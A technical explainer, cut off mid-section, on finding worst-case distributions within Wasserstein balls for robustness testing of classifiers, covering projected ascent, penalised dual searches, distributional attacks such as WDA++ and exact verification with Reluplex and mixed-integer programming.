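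The nominal distribution has mean 0 and covariance I. The search keeps every candidate isotropic and applies the rescaling above whenever a step leaves the ball. It runs for 200 iterations, with a step size that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 5% every 50 iterations. Zhang and colleagues report that the estimated worst-case loss typically levelled off after about 150 iterations, and that the final distribution's distance from the nominal one was within 1% of the maximum allowed. A search can settle near the edge of the ball like this and still stop far below the maximum loss, as the next example shows.

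The synthetic experiments test two predictions for a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. The first is that the radius a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its attention head dimension, the paper's measure of capacity. Across dimensions from 4 to 1,024, the fitted exponent was 0.453, compared with the predicted 0.5. The second is that the number of extra examples needed to keep the error down grows with the square of the radius. The data fitted this too, and the number of extra examples needed fell by over 40% as the head dimension rose from 16 to 256.

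Zhang and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the simulated worst case stayed below it in all 189 settings they tried. This supports the bound less strongly than it seems to, because a search that misses the true worst case finds a smaller loss, which is more likely to fall below the bound.

Their experiments on real text do not test the projection. In one, they shifted the embeddings of film-review sentences (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent them) in a random direction, without searching for a harmful one. They scaled the shift so that the mean embedding moved by the chosen radius, but did not enforce the exact W₂ ball on the full distribution of embeddings, and they call the experiment a qualitative sanity check. In another, they flipped the labels of some examples in the prompts given to 21 pretrained language models, which does not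 correspond to a Wasserstein ball either.

### What the isotropic restriction costs

Restricting the search to isotropic Gaussians makes the projection easy, but the most damaging distribution may not be isotropic. A small example, calculated by the author rather than taken from a paper, shows how much this can matter. The ball has radius 1 and is centred on a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance I in 20 dimensions. The loss of an input is the square of its first coordinate, so the average loss at the centre is 1.

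The true worst case is 4. The root-mean-square size of the first coordinate starts at 1 and can grow by at most the root-mean-square distance the inputs move, which the radius limits to 1. So it cannot exceed 2, and the loss cannot exceed 4. Doubling the first coordinate of every input reaches this limit and leaves the other 19 coordinates unchanged.

An isotropic Gaussian can't do that. It can move its mean along the first coordinate by a, or it can raise its standard deviation to 1 + u in all 20 directions at once. Its loss is a² + (1 + u)², and the ball requires a² + 20u² ≤ 1. Using the whole radius turns the loss into

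2 + 2u − 19u²

which is highest at u = 1/19, where it equals 2 + 1/19, or about 2.05. Almost all of the radius goes into moving the mean.

| | Mean of first coordinate | Standard deviation of first coordinate | Of the other 19 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True worst case | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Best isotropic Gaussian | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.05 |

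The isotropic search finds about a third of the possible increase in loss. The error is larger when the search is used to find a safe radius. Suppose an average loss of up to 2 is acceptable. The true worst case reaches 2 at a radius of 0.41, but the worst case among isotropic Gaussians reaches it only at 0.97, so anyone relying on the isotropic search would accept a radius more than twice the correct one.

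A compromise is to allow a separate standard deviation for each coordinate. The distance is still Euclidean, the projection is still a rescaling, and this family contains the true worst case here. However, how well the family does depends on the choice of axes. If the loss is the squared component along a line midway between the first two coordinates, the true worst case is still 4, but the best member of this family reaches only 2.91. If the line makes equal angles with all 20 axes, the result falls back to 2.05. A full covariance avoids this problem but has 230 distinct parameters instead of 21.

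For some losses, the isotropic restriction does not lower the worst-case value. If the loss is the squared length of the whole input, with a nominal average of 20, the same argument gives a limit of (√20 + 1)², or about 29.9. Stretching every coordinate by a factor of 1.22 reaches this limit, and the result is isotropic. The same is true of a linear loss. Lanzetti and colleagues show that its worst case moves every input by the full radius in the direction of the gradient, and that shift leaves an isotropic Gaussian isotropic.

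In their idealised setting, Zhang and colleagues assume that the model performs ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights). If the inputs also spread equally in all directions, the average error depends on the task's weights only through their squared length, so an isotropic search can reach the true worst case. But in their main experiment on capacity, they gave the inputs unequal spreads. Errors in some weights then matter more than errors in others, and an isotropic search may understate the worst case.

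For every quadratic loss, it is enough to search over Gaussians with full covariance matrices. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that if the ball's centre is Gaussian, some Gaussian attains the worst case over the entire ball. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, can compute that worst case without gradient ascent. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists several recent papers with similar results for control problems.

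When the loss is not quadratic, even a search over all Gaussians in the ball can fall short of the true worst case by an unlimited amount. With the same centre and radius, and a loss equal to the fourth power of the first coordinate, the highest average loss any Gaussian in the ball reaches is 48. Over all distributions in the ball, the average loss has no upper limit, because the search may move a share 1/R² of the inputs by a distance R. This uses a radius of about 1 however large R is, and adds about R² to the average loss. No Gaussian can reproduce this move, which changes a few inputs and leaves the rest where they are.

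### When step and projection use different metrics

Even inside the isotropic family, projected ascent can miss the best point. The natural implementation is to differentiate the loss with respect to m and s, take a step, and rescale. In the example with the squared first coordinate, this converges to a loss of 1.50 instead of the family's maximum of 2.05.

The search starts at the best isotropic Gaussian, which has a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 1.05. The derivatives of the loss are twice the mean and twice the standard deviation, so a step of 0.1 multiplies both by 1.2, giving 1.17 and 1.26, at a distance of 1.66 from the centre. Rescaling brings them to 0.70 and 1.16, where the loss is only 1.84. The next round lowers the loss to 1.63. The search converges to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.22, where the loss is 1.50. Smaller steps don't help, because they lead to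 the same point.

This happens because the rescaling is a projection in the coordinates m and √20 × s, but the step follows the gradient in m and s. In m and s the ball is an ellipsoid, so rescaling does not give the nearest point.

The correct step moves each input up the slope of the loss at that input, as Lanzetti and colleagues show for the gradient of an average loss under W₂. Here the slope is twice the first coordinate, so a step of 0.1 stretches that coordinate by 20%. A search with a full covariance takes this step, so its standard deviation along the first coordinate grows from 1 to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and 2.07. The projection then cuts it back to 2, the true worst case.

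An isotropic Gaussian has to stretch all 20 coordinates equally, so the closest it can come to stretching one of them by 20% is to stretch each by 1%. The raw derivative with respect to s stretches each by 20%, and dividing it by the number of dimensions corrects this. *Variational Inference with Mixtures of Isotropic Gaussians* (Petit-Talamon, Lambert and Korba, 2025) derives an update with this factor for a different purpose, fitting Gaussians to a complicated distribution. That update multiplies the variance by a square, so the variance can't become negative.

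With that correction, the search reaches 2.05 from any start whose mean is not exactly 0 in the first coordinate. If that coordinate of the mean is 0, the derivative with respect to it is also 0, and the corrected search stops at 1.50. A random start avoids this. Instead of using the correction, one can keep the raw derivatives and replace the rescaling with the true projection onto the ellipsoid, which takes a one-dimensional search.

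The error grows with the dimension. At radius 1, the mismatched search converges to (1 + 1/√d)², which is 1.50 for 20 dimensions and 1.07 for 768, while the true worst case stays at 4. In high dimensions, the search would show almost no effect. It would also level off on the edge of the ball, so checking for a plateau or a fully used budget would not reveal the problem.

Zhang and colleagues specify the rescaling but not how they scale the steps in s. For a loss that depends only on squared length, both versions of the search end at the correct point, so any mismatch would mainly affect their experiments with unequal spreads.

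### Mixtures and other distributions

The projection formula does not extend to mixtures of Gaussians, which draw each input from one of several Gaussians with fixed probabilities. Mixtures can describe populations with separate clusters, which a single Gaussian can't, but *Slicing the Gaussian Mixture Wasserstein Distance* (2025) notes that W₂ between mixtures has no explicit formula.

A search that moves part of the way from one Gaussian mixture to another along the optimal transport path usually arrives at a distribution that isn't a Gaussian mixture, so a short list of means and covariances can't describe it. Delon and Desolneux prove that the optimal transport plan between two mixtures is not a Gaussian mixture unless an affine map turns the first into the second. No affine map can turn one bell curve into two separate clusters, for example, because the plan must split the curve and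 send the halves in different directions.

Delon and Desolneux get around this by allowing only transport plans that are Gaussian mixtures. The problem then reduces to a small table with a row for each component of the first mixture and a column for each component of the second. The Gaussian formula gives the transport cost for each entry, and a linear programme finds the best table. Each component moves along its own Gaussian path, so the intermediate distributions are also mixtures. Stopping partway therefore works again, though the result may have more components than the proposal.

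The restricted distance is never smaller than W₂, so a ball that uses it lies inside the W₂ ball of the same radius, and any loss found there is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss over the W₂ ball. But the two distances can differ greatly. For example, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is almost identical in shape to an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −0.6 and 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8. The W₂ distance between them is about 0.03, but the restricted distance is √(0.6² + 0.2²), or 0.63, because it splits the single Gaussian into two identical halves and moves each to its own component. A search that uses the restricted distance with a radius of 0.5 around the single Gaussian would therefore exclude this mixture.

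The Gelbrich bound, by contrast, underestimates the W₂ distance. It gives 0 here because both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. A ball defined only by means and covariances would include every distribution with the same mean and variance as its center, however far away in W₂. The worst-case loss over that ball can therefore exceed the true worst case.

For general distributions, stopping part of the way along the path still gives the nearest point, but the path is hard to find. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* notes that computing Wasserstein distances is generically #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. If both distributions consist of finitely many points, a linear programme finds the optimal transport plan, but projected ascent would have to solve a new linear programme at every step that leaves the ball. For an average loss over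 a finite data set, duality usually makes these projections unnecessary.

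## How is the worst-case distribution found for a finite data set?

For a finite data set, a worst-case search moves all the data points at once, under one limit on their combined movement. If each moved point stays paired with its original, the Wasserstein ball becomes a norm ball of displacements, and the projection formulas for norms apply. Alternatively, the search can replace the limit with a penalty on distance, which removes the need for projection and lets it treat each point separately.

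### One budget for all the points

Suppose the data set has N points, each with 1/N of the mass, and point i moves by a distance dᵢ. If each moved point stays paired with its original, the transport plan is already known, and the limit becomes

(average of dᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

The exponent p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. Order 1 limits the average distance the points move, order 2 limits the root-mean-square distance, and order infinity limits the largest distance. With order infinity, each point therefore has its own ball of radius ε, as in an ordinary attack on separate images.

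In an example with two points and a radius of 1, the loss rises by 3 per unit of movement at the first point and by 1 at the second.

| Order | Limit | Best movements | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | each at most 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 2 | mean square at most 1 | 1.34 and 0.45 | 2.24 |
| 1 | mean at most 1 | 2 and 0 | 3 |

The rises are the mean, the root mean square and the maximum of the two slopes. Lowering the order from infinity to 2, or from 2 to 1, never reduces the worst-case loss, because the lower order allows every movement that the higher one allows.

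If each displacement is measured by its straight-line length, the projection changes that length but not the direction. Suppose a step proposes movements of 3 and 1. For order infinity, the projection clips both to 1. For order 2, it divides both by their root mean square, 2.24, which gives 1.34 and 0.45. For order 1, it subtracts 1 from both, which gives 2 and 0. All three results happen to match the best movements in the table. For orders 1 and 2, the divisor or the amount subtracted depends on the whole data set, so the search can't finish one batch of images before it starts the next.

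### What the fixed pairing leaves out

Keeping the original pairs never takes the search outside the ball, because the Wasserstein distance is the minimum over all pairings and so is at most the distance computed from the original pairs. But the original pairs can overstate the distance. Suppose two points at 0 and 1 move to 1.2 and 0. The average movement is 1.1 with the original pairs, but only 0.1 when 0 is matched with 0 and 1 with 1.2.

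This affects only the search's path, because the search can reach the same final data set with the original pairs by leaving the first point at 0 and moving the second to 1.2. If no point moves more than half the distance to its nearest neighbour in the data set, the original pairing is already optimal.

The fixed pairing also prevents the search from splitting a point's mass. Suppose there is a single data point, and the classifier makes an error once the input has moved by 2. In a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 1, the whole point can move by at most 1, which causes no error. Moving half its mass by 2 also stays within the ball and gives an error rate of 50%.

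With many points, splitting matters much less. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) proves that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one data point between two destinations and moves every other point whole. Sending all of the split point's mass to the nearer destination stays within the budget and changes the error rate by at most 1/N, which is 0.01 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images. If the loss is concave, no split is needed, because moving the whole point to the average of its destinations uses no more of the budget and gives at least as high a loss.

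### Pulling the whole data set back

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, extended PGD to orders between 1 and infinity. Let Gᵢ be the dual norm of the gradient at image i, and let q = p/(p − 1). For a small radius, they approximate the worst-case loss as

average loss + ε × (average of Gᵢ^q)^(1/q)

Each image moves in its steepest direction by a distance proportional to Gᵢ^(q−1). For order 2, an image with twice the gradient moves twice as far. For order infinity, all images move the same distance. If the change to each image is measured in l-infinity, this is the usual sign step.

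After each step, a transport solver finds the optimal matching between the original and perturbed data sets. If the distance between the two sets exceeds the radius, the algorithm applies the transport-path projection from the previous section, which places each image partway between its original and its match. In experiments, Bai and colleagues left out the solver because it was too slow, and instead paired each perturbed image with the image it came from. With these pairs, the projection multiplies every image's change by the same factor.

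For order 2 with l2 distances, this rescaling is the exact projection. With l-infinity distances, it gives a permitted data set but not the nearest one. On a linear loss, a search from the original images still moves directly toward the maximum, because each step follows the direction of steepest ascent in the same norm that defines the ball.

A joint budget also changes which loss function works. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding further changes to images that the classifier already gets wrong, which wastes budget. Bai and colleagues instead used a margin loss that compares the correct label's score with the highest other score, and set it to zero once the image is misclassified. They ran 50 steps on leading classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks. The average accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, was:

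| Attack | l-infinity, radius 8/255 | l2, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, order infinity | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| Order 2, margin loss | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| Order 2, margin loss set to zero after an error | 45.46 | 61.69 |

The order-2 ball contains the order-infinity ball, so its true worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than that of the order-infinity ball. The figures of 61.32% and 79.00% therefore result from the search failing to find the worst case.

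Bai and colleagues also used the linear approximation to estimate accuracy under attack without running a full attack. The estimate took at most 1.46 seconds for 100 images, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. They call it a lower bound, but this is guaranteed only as the radius approaches zero. At a radius of 8/255, the estimate exceeded some classifiers' accuracy under AutoAttack, so it isn't a certified bound.

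### A penalty in place of the projection

Duality gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Let c(z, x) be the cost of moving a unit of mass from x to z, which is the distance to the power p, and let the budget be ρ = εᵖ. Choose a price λ of at least zero for each unit of cost. A permitted distribution never spends more than ρ, so adding λ × (ρ − cost) to its average loss cannot lower it:

average loss ≤ λρ + average of (loss − λ × cost)

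On the right, no joint limit connects the points any more. The mass that starts at xᵢ can contribute at most

φ(xᵢ) = max over z of [L(z) − λ × c(z, xᵢ)]

and therefore, for every price,

worst-case loss ≤ λρ + average of φ(xᵢ)

Gao and Kleywegt prove that the lowest of these upper bounds equals the worst-case loss for any order of at least 1 and any positive radius, even when the nominal distribution is not a finite data set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) points out that this equality reduces a search over infinitely many distributions to a search for one number, provided that the average of φ can be computed.

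In the two-point example with order 2, the largest gain for a point with slope g comes from moving it g/(2λ), which raises φ by g²/(4λ). The upper bound on the rise in average loss is therefore λ + 5/(4λ). This bound is lowest at λ = 1.12, where it equals 2.24 and the movements are again 1.34 and 0.45.

With order 1, φ is infinite at the first point for any penalty below 3 per unit of movement, because each unit gains more than the penalty subtracts. At a penalty of 3, the bound is 3, which is correct. But the gain from moving the first point then equals the penalty, so the penalised problem doesn't determine how far to move it, and the distance has to be found from the budget.

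*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the worst-case loss is a concave function of the transport budget ρ, and that its slope is the best price. At the price of 1.12 above, raising ρ from 1 to 1.1 raises the worst-case loss by about 0.11.

For some losses, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) replaces the search over an order-1 Wasserstein ball with a finite convex programme. There may be no distribution that attains the worst-case loss. A search can then only approach that loss, by moving an ever smaller share of the mass ever further away.

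### When the penalised search can be trusted

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix a penalty λ on moving the data points, and the radius of the Wasserstein ball follows from it. From each data point, they run gradient ascent on the loss minus λ times the squared distance moved, usually measured in the l2 norm. The average squared distance moved then determines the radius. If every ascent reaches its true maximum, the average loss of the moved points equals the worst-case loss for that radius.

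For a data set of one image, the earlier two-pixel loss, 2a + 5b + 10ab, gives a worked example. With a penalty of 10 per unit of squared distance, the penalised loss is highest at (0.3, 0.4), which is 0.5 from the centre and has a loss of 3.8. The squared distance is 0.25, so the upper bound for that budget is 10 × 0.25 + (3.8 − 2.5) = 3.8. This equals the loss found, which proves that no distribution within an order-2 Wasserstein radius of 0.5 has a higher expected loss. Projected ascent with a radius of 0.5 could find the same point, but would not prove that it was the worst.

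This proof depends on finding the true maximum of the penalised loss. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the penalised loss is strongly concave whenever 2λ is greater than K. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches quickly with a suitable step size. Here K is 10, so any λ above 5 is large enough. Sinha and colleagues require a penalty greater than K, for transport costs scaled to have a curvature of at least 1. A large λ keeps movements small, so the guarantee usually covers only small radii.

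At lower values of λ, the ascent can stop at a local maximum below the global one. The computed φ is then too low, so λρ plus the average computed φ may not be an upper bound. The moved data set still gives a lower bound for the budget it uses, as with projected ascent.

Some radii may also be unreachable, even with perfect maximisation. Suppose the classifier makes an error once the input has moved by 2, and the penalty for moving is a weight times the squared distance. The point stays where it is if the weight is above 1/4 and moves by 2 if the weight is below 1/4. A radius between 0 and 2 requires a weight of exactly 1/4, with the point's mass split between those two positions.

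Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The gradient jumps where a unit switches on, so no finite K exists, and Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the other 2% had no guarantee. They suggest checking curvature at each training point, but this check is approximate because concavity must also hold at every point the ascent might reach.

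Training on these moved images made the digit classifier more resistant to small PGD attacks than training on PGD images did. It made the classifier less resistant than PGD training did to large attacks, and Sinha and colleagues call their method a heuristic for attacks of that size. Their guarantee for new data includes an error term that they say may be too large for security-critical use.

The search can meet a chosen transport budget by adjusting the penalty weight on transport cost as it runs. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) raise the weight when the average transport cost exceeds the budget and lower it when budget is left over. Their transport cost grows much faster once an image leaves its usual ball, which acts as a soft limit and replaces the projection.

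On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained this way had 44.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.5% after ordinary PGD training. On handwritten digits, both methods used a training radius of 0.3 and performed almost equally at that radius. Under PGD with a radius of 0.35, however, accuracy was 90.1% with the soft limit and 21.1% with ordinary PGD training. A likely reason is that the soft limit let some training images move beyond 0.3.

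*Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (2026) adjusts the penalty weight in the same way to steer a random process from one distribution to another when the starting distribution is uncertain. The algorithm moves a batch of starting points by penalised gradient steps until they settle, updates the weight and repeats with a new batch. It returns the points from every round, including those from before the weight has settled, so the combined set may not meet the constraint exactly.

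### Buying the cheapest errors first

To cause as many errors as possible, the search needs gradients only to find how far each image must move before its label changes. Suppose these distances are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for four images, and the Wasserstein ball has radius 1. With order infinity, no image can move farther than 1, so only the first two change label and the error rate is 50%.

With order 1, the total budget is 4. Changing the first three labels uses 3.5, and the remaining 0.5 is enough to move an eighth of the last image's mass, so the error rate is 3.125/4, or 78%. With order 2, each distance is squared. Changing the first two labels uses 1.25, and the remaining 2.75 is enough to move 69% of the third image's mass, so the error rate is 67%.

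If the distances are correct, it is optimal to first move the points that need the shortest moves to become errors. Duality confirms this for order 1, because a dual multiplier of 1/4 gives an upper bound of 78%, which equals the value this method reaches.

*Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in an attack called WDA++. For each image, the attack repeatedly steps towards whichever likely wrong label gains most on the correct one. Once the predicted label changes, it bisects the last step ten times to locate the boundary. It then sorts the images by their distance to the boundary and allocates the budget to the nearest ones first.

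The simpler attack, WDA, treats every image the same way. It leaves a share of each image's mass in place and moves the rest further than the radius would allow if all of the mass moved. If half of the mass moves, it can move up to 2ε for order 1 and about 1.41ε for order 2. WDA tries each wrong label for ten steps, then continues with the most promising one for another ten.

For one CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.44% accuracy on unaltered images, the results at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, as accuracy in per cent, were:

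| Attack | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 67.31 | – | – |
| Attack of Bai and colleagues | – | 52.03 | – |
| WDA, whole images moved | 67.60 | – | – |
| WDA, half of each image's mass moved | – | 72.67 | 60.96 |
| WDA++ | – | 36.91 | 23.81 |

Across 20 classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, WDA++ always gave lower order-2 accuracy than the attack of Bai and colleagues, by 0.55 to 19.2 percentage points. Le and colleagues explain that rescaling all changes by the same factor wastes budget on images that are hard to get misclassified, while WDA++ uses it on images that need only small changes.

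They also present the larger number of points as an advantage, since WDA can divide every image between two places. Their results do not support this. Splitting every image left accuracy at 72.67% in the order-2 ball, while the unsplit attack lowered it to 67.60% in the smaller order-infinity ball. When half of each image's mass stays in place, accuracy cannot fall below 46%, half its original value. WDA++ splits at most one image, as in the worst-case distribution of Gao and Kleywegt, so its advantage must come from how it finds errors and uses the transport budget to cause them.

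Le and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks overestimate robustness, which is true if an attacker can share one budget among all images. If each image has its own limit, the order-infinity figures are still the relevant ones.

### How far apart the bounds are

Le and colleagues also bound the order-1 worst-case loss from both sides. If the loss never rises by more than S per unit of distance, the worst-case loss is at most the average loss plus S × ε. This bound can be far too high, because the loss may be steepest where it doesn't help the search. In their example, the loss has slope 1 near zero and 1/2 further out, and the only data point is at 2. The worst-case loss rises by only ε/2, half the increase the bound allows.

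A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions. The upper bound uses the largest slope in any region. The lower bound comes from moving a tiny share of one data point's probability very far through a region that is unbounded in a steep direction. The two bounds are equal in one numerical example, which uses a network with two inputs and eight hidden units.

Le and colleagues do not report the gap for their image classifiers, and they call checking every region impractical. The lower bound would also be of little use for understanding valid images, because the distant point lies far outside the range from black to white.

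The lower bound in their extension to smooth networks cannot hold for all such networks. It grows in proportion to the radius without limit, but the cross-entropy loss is bounded whenever the network's outputs are bounded, as they are when the last layer applies tanh.

### Searching over maps and generators

The penalised search moves only the points it was given, so a new input needs a new search. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, look instead for a transport map T, a rule that sends any input x to a worse one, T(x). With a squared-distance penalty, the map should maximise

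average of [L(T(x)) − λ × |T(x) − x|²]

If the nominal distribution has a density, no single point has positive mass, so splitting is unnecessary and a map can do as well as any transport plan.

Cheng and colleagues alternate between gradient steps on the sample points and on the model whose loss those points are meant to raise. At the same time, they train a neural network to reproduce the points' movements, so that it can also move inputs outside the sample. Their convergence theorems cover strong and weak penalties under various conditions, but guarantee only convergence to a stationary point. Making the remaining gradient ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many steps. At a stationary point, the gradient of the loss at each moved input exactly balances the gradient of the penalty. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) shows that this is the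 first-order condition for a worst-case distribution in Wasserstein space.

Another approach changes the parameters of a generator, a program that turns random noise into simulated data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models*, apply it to choosing investment portfolios. They search a norm ball around the generator's trained parameters for the values that make the simulated losses worst. They use the one-step dual-norm formula for small radii, and for larger ones they alternate projected ascent with improvements to the portfolio.

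The projection is again easy, but the radius now limits changes to the parameters rather than the data. Suppose changing the parameters by one unit moves every simulated outcome by at most M. Pairing outcomes that come from the same noise then shows that changing the parameters by at most r moves the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most M × r. The reverse does not hold, because the Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that no nearby generator can produce.

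Zhang and Li prove that, with high probability, the worst simulated loss plus an error term is an upper bound on the true expected loss. The guarantee requires that some generator in the ball match the real distribution and that the maximum over the ball be exact. Projected ascent may find a lower value than this maximum.

Two other methods limit the generator by how well it still fits the original data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) measures this fit by the training loss of a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) extends the idea to other generators and shows that such a limit controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution to the generated one. This divergence compares how likely each outcome is under the two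 distributions. If a generator sends 1% of its output to places where the original data never occur, the divergence is about 0.01, however distant those places are. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, grows with how far that 1% moves.

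## How close does projected ascent come to the true worst case?

Projected ascent is certain to reach the worst-case loss only if the loss is concave, and a neural network's loss usually isn't. On four small digit classifiers whose exact worst case is known, it missed between 11% and 43% of the images whose classification a permitted change could flip. On models with misleading gradients, it can miss nearly all such images.

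### What theory guarantees

If the loss is smooth and concave and the uncertainty set is convex, every stationary point is a global maximum, and projected ascent finds one from any start. At a stationary point, no permitted direction raises the loss to first order. The straight line from there to any other permitted point stays inside the set, so the loss does not rise at the start of that line. Because the loss is concave, it cannot rise further along the line either.

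A standard theorem also gives the speed. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance and the step size is 1/K, the loss after T steps is below the maximum by at most

K × D² / (2T)

where D is the distance from the start to a maximum. With K = 10 and D = 1, fifty steps come within 0.1 of the worst case.

If the loss is not concave, projected ascent is only guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, and which one depends on where it starts. Suppose the loss is x² − 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1. The slope, 2x − 0.5, is positive above 0.25 and negative below it. A search that starts above 0.25 therefore climbs to x = 1, where the loss is 0.5, while one that starts below 0.25 climbs to the true maximum of 1.5 at x = −1. If the start is drawn uniformly from the interval, the search misses the true maximum 37.5% of the time, whatever the step size.

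Ascent from a random start is less likely to reach the global maximum when there are more coordinates, because the probabilities multiply. If the loss is the sum of this function over 20 independent coordinates, ascent reaches the global maximum of 30 only if all 20 coordinates start on the correct side, which has probability 0.625²⁰, or about one in 12,000. About 84% of random starts finish with a loss between 20 and 25.

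A search started at the centre finds the maximum at once, because the slope there is −0.5 in every coordinate and ascent therefore moves towards the end with the higher loss. But if the loss in each coordinate were x², the centre would be the worst place to start, because the slope there would be zero and the search would never leave the minimum. Almost any random start would reach the maximum.

### Why exact search is hard, and one exception

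Even a quadratic loss is hard to maximise over a box, which is the shape of the l-infinity ball. The max-cut problem shows why. It asks how to divide points, some of them joined by lines, into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Give each point i a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1, and let the loss be the sum of

(1 − xᵢxⱼ) / 2

over all lines from i to j. At a corner of the box, every coordinate is −1 or 1, and the loss counts the lines between the two groups. The loss is linear in each coordinate when the others stay fixed, so some corner attains the maximum. A fast method for maximising any quadratic over a box would therefore solve max-cut, which is NP-hard.

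The problem is no easier for ReLU networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output in a given range. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The inputs stand for true-or-false variables, small groups of ReLUs output 1 for each clause that holds, and the last layer adds these outputs. The total can equal the number of clauses only if some input satisfies the whole formula.

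Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear, and a linear programme can search all the inputs that produce this pattern. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Reluplex, a solver built by Katz and colleagues, avoids checking most of them. It lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily, repairs the disagreements one by one, and tries the two states separately only when repairs keep failing. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that in many cases this split is unnecessary. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. One property was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

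A quadratic over an l2 ball is an exception, because we can find its exact maximum even when it isn't concave. Add a term to the loss that is zero on the edge of the ball and positive inside:

L(x) + (λ/2) × (ε² − |x|²)

For any λ ≥ 0, this sum is at least as large as the loss everywhere in the ball. If λ is also at least the greatest upward curvature of the loss in any direction, the sum is concave, so any stationary point of the sum is its global maximum. If that point lies on the edge of the ball, where the sum equals the loss, no point in the ball has a higher loss. The penalised search of Sinha and colleagues yields a proof for the same reason.

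In the two-pixel example, with loss 2a + 5b + 10ab on a disc of radius 1, the greatest upward curvature is 10. At any edge point where projected ascent stops, the gradient points straight outwards, so it equals λ times the point itself. For a quadratic loss on an l2 ball, λ at a global maximum is always at least as large as the greatest upward curvature. The search stopped at (−0.8, −0.6), where the gradient is (−4, −3) and λ is only 5, so a higher point must exist. At the true maximum, near (0.64, 0.76), λ is about 15.

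A box needs a separate λ for each coordinate, and even the best choice can leave a gap between the upper bound and the true maximum. For example, if the three corners of a triangle are split into two groups, at most two of the triangle's three sides can connect the groups, but the lowest upper bound this method gives is 2.25.

### Many restarts with similar results

Theory guarantees little for networks, so the evidence for projected ascent comes from experiments. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points in the l-infinity ball around individual test images. For each image, the final losses were tightly grouped, with no outliers. The searches had found more than one maximum, since their end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped on the line between two of them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients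 would find much higher maxima, and therefore that a network that resists projected ascent would resist all such attacks.

Restarts still lower the measured accuracy, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to flip a label. On their digit classifier, trained against PGD with a radius of 0.3, the accuracy in per cent was:

| Steps | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 89.3 |

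In this test, adding 19 starts lowered accuracy more than adding 60 steps did. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on models trained to be robust, because the restarts cover more of the input space.

However, similar final losses do not show that the search has come close to the maximum. If the earlier example had 3,072 independent coordinates instead of 20, the size of a small colour photograph, the maximum loss would be 4,608. Almost all of 100,000 random starts would finish within 3% of 3,456, at widely separated corners of the box, and all 100,000 would finish far below the maximum. The input coordinates of a real network interact, so the example doesn't prove that its loss behaves this way. But it does show that restarts alone cannot establish how close the search came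 to the maximum, which requires an exact method.

### The comparison with exact verification

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made that comparison on small networks. They described each ReLU by linear constraints and one switch, s, that must be 0 or 1. If the input x of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output y satisfies

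y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u × s, y ≤ x − l × (1 − s)

With s = 1 these constraints force y = x, and with s = 0 they force y = 0. A solver then looks for a permitted image on which a wrong label scores higher than the correct one. Given enough time, it either finds such an image or proves that none exists.

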